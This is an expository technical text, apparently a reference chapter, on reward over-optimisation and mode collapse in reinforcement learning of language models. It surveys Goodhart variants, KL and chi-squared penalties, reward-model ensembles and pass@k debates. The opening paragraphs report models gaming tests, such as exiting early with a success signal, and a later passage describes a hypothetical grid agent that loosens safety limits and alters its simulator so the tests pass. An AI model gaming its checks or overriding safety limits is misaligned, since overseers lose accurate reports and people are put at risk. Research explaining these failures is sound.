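In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then tuned it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from the company's own training that they knew to be vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, for example by making the test program exit with a success signal before any test had failed. Its proxy score rose during training without it doing the work the score was meant to measure, so the study shows that training towards a flawed score can teach a model to exploit the flaw. It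 does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and told the model about the cheats.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some attempts when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured its time horizon in June 2026. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours if successful cheats counted as failures to more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not regard the figures as robust. This case shows only a score being gamed, because METR was testing a finished model and the test did not change its parameters. The model may well have learned to cheat from rewards in training, but a time horizon cannot show that.

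## Causes of over-optimisation and what limits it

Suppose the proxy score $r$ of a sample equals its true score $R$ plus an error $X$. Tuning to $r$ favours both good samples and samples that the reward model overrates. How much of the gain in $r$ is also a gain in $R$ depends on the errors.

### Independent noise

In the simplest case, the true score and the error are independent and normally distributed among the reference model's samples, with averages of zero and variances $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$. Samples with proxy score $r$ then have an average true score of

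$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_X^2}\; r.$$

Selecting samples by their proxy score $r$ raises the average true score $R$ and the average error $X$ in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, a proxy gain of 2 consists of a true gain of 1 and an increase of 1 in the error. If the error's variance is three times that of the true score, the true gain is 0.5. The KL-penalised optimum splits its gain in the same way, because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{R/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. It raises the average true score by $\sigma_R^2/\beta$ and the average error by $\sigma_X^2/\beta$.

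David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Marilyn Strathern worded the law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The regressional form is mild because the true score, though it falls short of the proxy, keeps rising with it.

The declines that Gao and colleagues measured therefore need another cause. Best-of-n and the penalised optimum adjust a sample's probability based only on its proxy score, so stronger optimisation with these methods can lower the average true score only if, over some part of the proxy's range, the average true score falls as the proxy score rises.

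### Errors on unusual outputs

A reward model learns from ordinary samples and may be badly wrong about rare ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure extremal, because the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds at extreme values.

An invented example shows how this produces a decline. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is a meaningless template with a true score of −2, but the reward model gives it a 5. The reward model scores every other sample correctly, and those scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

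| Best of | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.74 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 4.35 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | −2.00 |

The true score rises while most sets of candidates contain no template, then collapses. An ordinary check of the reward model would probably miss the fault. On the reference model's samples, the reward model's scores correlate at 0.98 with the true scores, and a developer who inspected 500 of those samples would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no template.

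Real reward models meet the main assumption, that accuracy on ordinary samples is a poor guide to accuracy on unusual ones. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. For Reddit summaries, the largest of these reward models were nearly equal in how accurately they predicted held-out human choices, averaging 71.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different summaries first out of 16 more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further on samples from a policy tuned with reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

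### Heavy-tailed errors

Rare but very large errors can also cause over-optimisation. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy score is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy scores and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

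Suppose an error exceeds a large $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion samples from the reference model. A policy that produces one of these samples once in every thousand attempts, and otherwise copies the reference model, raises its average proxy score by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. If it instead produces samples with errors above a million, once in 100,000 attempts, the gain is still at least 10 and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

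These policies produce almost the same text as the reference model, so their true scores hardly change. No KL penalty, however strong, prevents this. The formula for the penalised optimum also fails, because its normalising sum $Z$ is infinite.

Kwa and colleagues reach a similar result for selecting samples by proxy score. If the error is independent of the true score and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the proxy score required to keep a sample eventually brings the average true score of the kept samples back to its starting level. If the error and the true score are independent and light-tailed, and the true score has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true score without limit.

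One study tested whether the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The study also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the most overrated sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points.

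Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the declines in these reward models, though a few tens of thousands of samples cannot rule out very rare, very large errors. A pass-or-fail score cannot have a heavy tail, but other scores, such as a trading agent's profits, may well have one. Capping such a score removes the tail but also teaches the agent to ignore the largest gains and losses.

Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the measured declines arise because error and true score depend on each other. In one of their examples, true scores are normal with variance 1. Samples with true scores between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other samples have no error. The tails are light, and the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Even so, the average true score is 0.87 among samples with a proxy score of 2 but only 0.29 among those with a proxy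 score of 4, because nearly all of the latter are ordinary samples with lucky errors. (At very high proxy scores it approaches 1, not 0 as the paper has it, because the better of the ordinary samples need less luck.)

### Very large outcome spaces

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true score a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. Their agent acts in an environment and gets a score that depends only on the outcome. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $v$. This threshold lies between the performance of an agent that knows nothing, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies still, and the usually much lower performance of an agent that expertly maximises a score unrelated to what people want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*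 (2026), by the same researchers, interprets catastrophe as the undoing of benefits produced by past human activity.

To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(v \log_2 \frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2 \frac{1-v}{1-u}\right)$$

bits of information about the true score. Here $u$ is the average true score from maximising an unrelated score, plus half its standard deviation. The number $p$ is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because the proxy has to identify a safe outcome in whatever situation arises, so it needs a long list of alternatives.

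If $v = 0.5$ and $u = 0.001$, the bracketed expression is about 4 bits. If $p$ is also one in a million, the proxy needs about four million bits. A comparison between two samples provides at most one bit, so the developer would need at least that many comparisons, about 60 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected.

The theorem assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about another. Reward models do not meet this assumption, since they predict people's choices between new samples much better than chance. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and $p$ then refers to groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ would still be tiny, assuming that all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same situations. That assumption is doubtful for broad groups. For example,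 a capable agent can almost always bring about some outcome in which the lights stay on, so if the group of all such outcomes is safe, $1/p$ is close to 1.

The result also has little bearing on a model that writes one summary of a known post. Such a model can produce any text with certainty, so $p$ is 1 and the bound is only 4 bits. The result is more relevant to agents in situations that nobody foresaw. In the paper's hypothetical example, a coding agent for an electricity grid is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The paper contains no experiments, so this cause is still theoretical, whereas errors on unusual outputs are well documented.

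### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the samples on which the reward model is accurate, and stopping early has much the same effect. In the template example, a developer who stops at the best of 100 samples, about 3.6 nats from the reference model, gets close to the highest true score. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this for their agents. They show that, however few bits a proxy is allowed, there is some proxy that an agent can optimise to a limited strength and do better than an agent that has no information.

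It is difficult to choose the right strength for the KL penalty. According to Aouad and colleagues, the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify 2.3 more nats. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tuned a policy to a single reward model with PPO. They needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which considerably reduced the final quality.

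The KL penalty can still prevent the true score from collapsing. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tuned a language model to maximise the score from a small reward model and used a larger one as the true score. The true score was 16.37 before tuning, 9.16 after tuning without a penalty, and 16.81 after tuning with the best KL penalty.

A KL penalty increases as the tuned model moves away from the original, whatever the cause, so it discourages a real improvement as much as an equally improbable exploit. The penalty is adequate when errors in the score have light tails and the developer can check the true score often enough to choose the penalty's strength. Otherwise, it guarantees nothing. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why tuning to imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

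### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each sample with several reward models, because they may make different mistakes. Suppose five models give a bad sample 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and all give a decent sample 0.7. The bad sample still has the higher mean, 0.8 compared with 0.7. Two more conservative rules rank the decent sample higher. Taking the lowest score gives the bad sample 0, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives it −0.48. The decent sample stays at 0.7 under both rules.

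Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model supplied the true score, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people. Best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples did not over-optimise under either conservative rule, but it did under the mean when labels were noisy. Final true scores were up to about 30 per cent higher than with single reward models, and up to about 75 per cent higher with noisy labels. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, and it did not noticeably reduce performance.

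Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data, were less optimistic. They compared ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest reward models selected the best of several Reddit summaries, the selected summary beat one from the untuned policy 85.3 per cent of the time with a single model, 87.3 per cent with the fine-tuning ensemble and 90 per cent with the pretraining ensemble. The judge was a still larger reward model trained on the same data. Evaluation with a separate language model that had not seen those data showed more over-optimisation after reinforcement learning, so a judge trained on the same preferences can miss shared faults.

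Even the pretraining ensemble did not fix some faults. In the assistant task, lists rose from about 8 per cent of answers in the preference data to roughly half of answers after tuning. Reddit summaries doubled in length. News summaries tuned for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so a conservative rule had no disagreement to penalise.

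The difference between the two studies probably comes from the type of fault as well as the data. An ensemble helps with errors that come from chance in training, but not with a preference for lists or length that every member learns from the same comparisons. Scoring a sample with five models also takes about five times as much compute, and a pretraining ensemble requires five pretraining runs. Developers must also fix the constant that each reward model can add to its scores, because otherwise the lowest of the five scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by pulling the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists variants that need less compute, in which the members share most of one network or the developer averages their parameters into a single model.

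### Chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a sample that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and as 1,000 in the chi-squared average. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the reference model has a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

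The researchers also prove a guarantee. Let $c > 0$ be the correlation between the proxy and true scores on the reference model's samples, and measure both gains in standard deviations of the corresponding scores on those samples. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{c}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

In the template example, this guarantees a true gain of at least 1.13 at the best of 10 and 1.21 at the best of 100; the actual gains are 1.51 and 2.08. At the best of 1,000 the guarantee falls to −0.43, which correctly allows for the gain having disappeared. The theorem requires finite variances but not light tails, so it covers many cases in which a KL penalty fails. However, it does not guarantee that any policy will improve, and a developer can only estimate $c$ from samples with known true scores.

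In the language-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty reached a true score of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty. The difference is small, but the chi-squared results were more consistent, with a standard deviation across five runs of 0.07, compared with 0.27 for KL. The researchers chose both penalties using the true score, which a developer would not have. They also found that a policy could exploit the larger reward model that supplied the true score.

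What the penalty measures matters more for agents that take many steps, because small changes to each action can add up to a very different situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalties on changes in the agent's actions did not improve on the original policy, but a chi-squared penalty on changes in the combinations of states and actions that occurred reduced the loss by about a third.

### Pessimistic and softened selection

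Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same chi-squared penalty when the model answers, without tuning the model. The chi-squared optimum multiplies a sample's probability by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, while the KL optimum multiplies it by the exponential of the score divided by $\beta$. With a threshold of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, a score of 5 gets twice the factor of a score of 3 under the chi-squared penalty and 55 times the factor under the KL penalty.

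Their method draws candidates and accepts each with a probability based on this factor. Once there are enough candidates, drawing more does not change the distribution of the output, so the true score cannot decline as $n$ grows. They prove that the true score under best-of-n does decline beyond some $n$. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while their method's levelled off.

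No selection method can fully make up for an inaccurate reward model. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's samples, and let $C$ be the ratio of the ideal policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the ideal policy's samples. Huang and colleagues prove that every method has cases in which it falls short of the ideal policy by at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$, this lower bound is 0.25.

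Soft best-of-n also converges to a fixed distribution as $n$ grows. Aminian and colleagues' theory of it assumes bounded scores, so it does not cover heavy-tailed scores.

The table compares these methods on the template example, giving the average true score at a good setting and at one that optimises too hard. The first two rows assume unlimited candidates.

| Method | Good setting | True score | Too strong | True score |
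|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n | $\beta = 1$ | 0.75 | $\beta = 0.5$ | −1.00 |
| Chi-squared selection | Threshold 1.4 | 1.83 | Threshold 3 | −1.11 |
| Ordinary best-of-n | $n = 100$ | 2.08 | $n = 10{,}000$ | −2.00 |

Ordinary best-of-n does best here because it uses only the order of the scores, so the template's inflated score of 5 counts no more than any other top score. But all three methods fail if the developer chooses the wrong setting, and even a method that is stable as $n$ grows has a strength setting that the developer must tune.

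The published experiments do not show which remedies work better, because they use different models, judges and budgets. Coste and colleagues held the number of samples and training steps fixed, but their ensembles used five reward models for every sample. A fair comparison would also test a single reward model with that extra compute, or with more labels.

### Fresh labels

The remedies above limit the damage from errors in the reward model, while new human comparisons of the tuned policy's own samples can correct those errors. In the template example, only one in 1,000 of the reference model's samples is a template, but under best-of-100 sampling nearly one in ten outputs is. Labellers who compare these outputs would soon notice the fault, and a reward model retrained on their choices would score the template lower.

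If the old reward model ranks the fresh samples, as in some forms of online DPO, its errors remain. Fresh human labels improved Ziegler and colleagues' summaries, but more labels from people who rewarded copying would also have reinforced that fault. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask the developer about outcomes it is unsure of, but they have not tested this. In each new round of tuning, the model can also learn to exploit an error that the previous labels did not cover, so the developer has to keep checking.

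### Scores that a program can check

A test suite or answer key avoids the errors of a learned reward model, and its score is bounded, but it is still a proxy. If a sorting function is scored on twenty tests, one that only stores the twenty expected answers gets the same score as a correct one. An agent that can edit files may also change the tests.

Tests are least reliable on hard problems. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's programs are correct and 1 per cent are wrong but pass. A passing program is then correct 91 per cent of the time. On a harder problem, where only 0.1 per cent of programs are correct and 1 per cent are still wrong but pass, a passing program is correct 9 per cent of the time. Drawing more samples does not lower the share of passing programs that are correct, because they all have the same score, but tuning can, because training may favour whichever kind of passing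 program is easier to learn.

Developers can reduce these errors by adding tests that the training score does not use and by preventing the model from accessing the test files. A proof checker is stricter than any finite set of tests because a proof that passes establishes the formal statement. However, someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the checker cannot detect a mistake in the translation.

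## Loss of variety in the outputs

Tuning a model to maximise a score can make its outputs less varied, even if the score measures quality perfectly. The expected score is an average over individual samples, so covering several good answers doesn't raise it. Researchers use the term mode collapse when nearly all the probability ends up on one answer or one kind of answer. They commonly blame it on too little exploration or too weak a penalty, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective itself is the cause.

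Training can even widen the gap in probability between two answers with the same score. Suppose a model has one logit per answer and gives the correct answer A a probability of 0.4, the correct answer B 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.5. Correct answers score 1 and wrong answers 0. The policy gradient for each logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score, which is 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B. If training follows the exact gradient until the model is right 99 per cent of the time, A has a probability of about 96 per cent and B about 3 per cent, so A has gone from 4 times as likely as B to about 30 times as likely.

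### Equal and nearly equal scores under a KL penalty

The KL-penalised optimum keeps the reference model's odds between equally good answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between two samples by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, this factor is 1 at every $\beta$, so in the example above, A stays four times as likely as B. Weakening the penalty therefore can't make a correct but unusual proof more likely relative to the standard one, because a checker gives both a score of 1.

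When the penalty is weak, even a slight difference in score makes the higher-scoring answer almost certain. With $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in that answer's favour by $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum leaves every answer some probability, but an answer with odds of one in $10^{43}$ will never appear in practice. The paper's conclusion that the penalty prevents mode collapse is therefore true only in a formal sense.

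Two answers with different scores are equally likely at exactly one value of $\beta$. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, an answer that scores 0.75 is 6.7 times as likely under the reference model as an answer that scores 1. The two become equally likely at $\beta = 0.13$. The higher-scoring answer is 0.8 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 0.15$, 1.8 times as likely at 0.10, and about ten billion times as likely at 0.01. To keep both answers, a developer would have to set $\beta$ within a narrow range, which differs from one pair of answers to the next.

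They also trained a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters to answer either 1 or 2, with both answers earning a score of 1. Across several penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the untuned model already favoured. The penalised optimum explains a preference for 1 but not the runs that settled on 2, so chance during training probably contributed to the collapse.

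### Entropy, distinct outputs and pass@k

One measure of variety is entropy, the average of $-\log \pi(y)$ over the policy's samples. Two answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.50 nats, which falls to 0.13 nats if the probabilities become 0.97 and 0.03. Entropy counts differences in wording as much as differences in substance, so a policy that writes the same proof in 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of 6.9 nats. Researchers often measure entropy per token instead, but token-level variety can change differently from variety among finished outputs, as *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found when it compared supervised and reward-based tuning.

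Other measures compare a set of finished samples. Some count the distinct word sequences. Others convert each sample to a vector that represents its meaning and average the distances between the vectors. A third kind sorts the samples into groups that a reader would consider different answers.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, it equals $1 - (1-p)^k$. Researchers usually draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

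$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ includes a correct one. With 2 correct samples out of 10, this gives 0.78 for $k = 5$. Pass@k measures coverage of problems, not of answers, because ten different correct proofs of one theorem count the same as one.

On a single problem, pass@k always rises with pass@1. Across several problems, the averages can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example.

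| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, problem 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Success rate, problem 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Success rate, problem 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Success rate, problem 4 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Average pass@10 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Average pass@100 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The tuned model is ahead up to $k = 7$ and behind from $k = 8$, even though its average success rate on the two hard problems has not fallen. A hundred attempts were already enough to solve problem 3, so doubling the success rate there gains almost nothing. On problem 4, the rate fell so far that a hundred attempts, which used to solve it almost every time, now almost never do.

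### Variety in feedback-tuned models

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) gave an early, careful measurement of this loss. Kirk and colleagues tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the Reddit summaries and comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, once with demonstrations only and once with PPO and a reward model as well. Each model then wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post varied much less after PPO, both in their word sequences and in their sentence vectors. A third measure, based on contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike.

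Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety between the methods. The researchers suspect that their measures don't suit long answers, so this result is weak evidence either way. A stronger KL penalty made summaries of the same post less varied, even though the penalised optimum approaches the more varied reference model as the penalty grows. This loss must therefore have come from the training process, not the optimum.

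### Base models that overtake tuned ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds abilities or only concentrates existing ones. They compared tuned models with their base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The main mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and their developers had tuned them with GRPO.

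The tuned models scored higher at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the tuned model ever solved.

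Lower entropy accounts for only part of the loss. Raising the tuned model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly, but the tuned model still did worse. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a model trained on texts generated by a stronger reasoning model stayed above its base model at every $k$.

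Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit the tuned model's. Their results support the weaker claim that these training runs mostly made solutions the base model could already produce more frequent. Failing 256 attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a success rate of one in 1,000 fails all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time. For a user who can make only a few attempts, an increase from one success in 1,000 to one in ten is as useful as a new ability.

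### Longer training and doubts about the metric

One reply was that the training runs had been too short. In ProRL (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and concluded that longer training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains shrank after thousands of steps, and performance then stalled or began to fall.

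Other critics attribute the crossing to pass@k itself. Mathematics checkers test only the final answer, and a lucky guess becomes likely over many attempts. A program that guessed at random among the 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem would have a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to school mathematics problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's lead on these problems, though the samples are small. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where it is much harder to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

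Yang (September 2026) raised a statistical objection in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. The estimates for neighbouring values of $k$ come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each $k$ can't establish that two curves cross. Yang accepts a crossing only if a confidence band for the whole curve shows the tuned model ahead at some small $k$ and behind at a larger one. Of nine public tuned models, tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per sample, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for testing several models. Four of the nine were among Yue and colleagues' main examples. A model can also fail this test because there were too few problems, so these results make the earlier crossings less certain but don't refute them.

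The token limit also matters, because a sample that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR, a public reasoning model, ran out in 12.2 per cent of its samples, and its base model ran out in 30.6 per cent. The two models' curves didn't cross at that limit. They appeared to cross at 16,000 tokens, but the confidence band confirmed a crossing only at 32,000.

### The dispute in 2026

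Yang then tested four tuned models on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training problems, with 32,000 tokens and 128 samples per problem. Both 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model, DeepScaleR somewhere between $k = 11$ and $k = 61$ and the ProRL model between $k = 12$ and $k = 63$, so prolonged training had not removed the loss. The two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss.

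Yang also trained a small Qwen model with GRPO in four settings and tested it on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

Tuning improved results on hard problems on average, but the tuned model never solved 2 to 3 per cent of the problems that the base model solved, and these caused the losses at large $k$. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while the ProRL model solved one 105 times and the other never, a difference far too large for chance. On the problems it no longer solved, the tuned model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct solutions, the tuned model failed to finish most of them correctly.

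Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, claims to settle the dispute with a theorem. In Liu's model, a policy chooses among solution strategies, and each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems. The probabilities must sum to one, so one strategy can become more likely only if another becomes less likely. Every update that raises pass@1 therefore makes some problem less likely to be solved. If the hardest problems are among those affected, the base model must overtake the tuned one at large $k$.

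Suppose algebra solves 80 per cent of problems, geometry solves the other 20, and the untuned policy picks each method half the time. Its pass@1 is 0.50 and its pass@3 is 0.875. A policy that always uses algebra has a pass@1 and a pass@3 of 0.80.

The argument assumes that the policy picks its method without regard to the problem. A network that recognises geometry problems can use geometry for those and algebra for the rest, so no problem's success rate has to fall. Liu proves that none will fall if each problem has its own policy and training follows the exact gradient. Real networks are somewhere between these two extremes, one choice of method for all problems and a separate policy for each, so the argument explains how a loss can arise but not whether a given model will have one.

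*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite pattern for tool-using agents. On one category of tasks, the tuned agent scored 0.335 at $k = 1$, slightly below its base model's 0.363, but it overtook the base model near $k = 4$ and led by 4 points at $k = 64$. The gain is modest and limited to one category, but it counts against a general rule that reinforcement learning only concentrates ability. The best-supported view is that GRPO on mathematics mostly makes known solutions more frequent, and that small models can completely lose the ability to solve a few problems. There is too little evidence on larger models and agents to say how far this applies to them.

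### Scoring a set of samples

A developer who wants variety can put it into the objective by scoring a set of $k$ samples together. If $S$ is the score of the set and $S_{-i}$ its score without sample $i$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[S] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} (S - S_{-i})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Big].$$

The score of the other samples, $S_{-i}$, is a valid baseline because it doesn't depend on sample $i$. Subtracting it gives each sample credit for what it adds to the others. Suppose the score is the number of different correct proofs, and the policy writes proof A twice, proof B once and one wrong proof. Proof B gets a credit of 1. Each copy of A gets 0, because removing it leaves the other copy, and the wrong proof also gets 0. The update therefore doesn't favour a common correct proof over a mistake. The score also depends on a method for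 deciding which proofs count as different, and a policy can exploit errors in that method as it would any other faulty score.

Training for pass@k is the special case in which the set scores 1 if any sample is correct. A correct sample then gets credit only when all the others are wrong, and the gradient for a problem with success rate $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$. At $k = 8$, the multiplier is 7.5 when $p$ is 1 per cent but 0.06 when $p$ is 50 per cent. Training thus concentrates on hard problems and nearly stops improving the model on problems it already solves half the time.

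The policy that chooses between algebra and geometry shows what this costs in single-sample quality.

| Policy maximises | Share of algebra | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pass@2 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Pass@8 | 55% | 0.53 | 0.997 |

Giving up a third of the accuracy of a single answer makes sense if a program can check all eight samples and pick the right one, but not if a user reads only one.

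### Matching a target distribution

Another approach is to decide which distribution the policy should have and construct a reward whose optimum is that distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with a small change to the score, which they call MARA. Among the samples that score above a threshold, the program picks the one that the reference model considers most probable, $z$. Every sample $y$ above the threshold then gets the score

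$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The extra term gives a larger reward to good samples that are less probable under the reference model. In the formula for the penalised optimum, the reference probability of $y$ cancels, so all good samples become equally likely. On the task of answering 1 or 2, many runs with MARA gave the two answers about equally often and were correct as often as ordinary runs.

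A small Qwen3 model was also tuned on chat prompts. One reward model supplied the training score, and another scored answers to separate test prompts. In the table, RLOO is REINFORCE with the average score of the other samples as its baseline.

| Method | Training score | Test score | Distinct answers | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
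| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, KL in the other direction | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA's training score was at most 0.23 below RLOO's, so the loss of quality was small here, and its test score was higher. The gain in variety is less certain. With standard errors of about 0.25, only the count of distinct answers in the last row shows a clear gain, and variety of meaning did not improve. The method also ignores differences in quality above the threshold. Taken literally, its target gives an awkward wording the same probability as a natural one if both are above the threshold, and there are usually many more awkward wordings.

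*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each score by the current probability of the outcome. Common outcomes then receive less reward per sample, and training converges to a policy that gives each outcome a probability proportional to its score. With scores of 0 or 1, all correct answers become equally likely and wrong ones disappear. With graded scores, the method can greatly reduce the average score. If one answer scores 1 and nine others score 0.3, the policy gives the best answer only 27 per cent of the time and averages 0.49, compared with 1 if it always gave the best answer.

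### Entropy control

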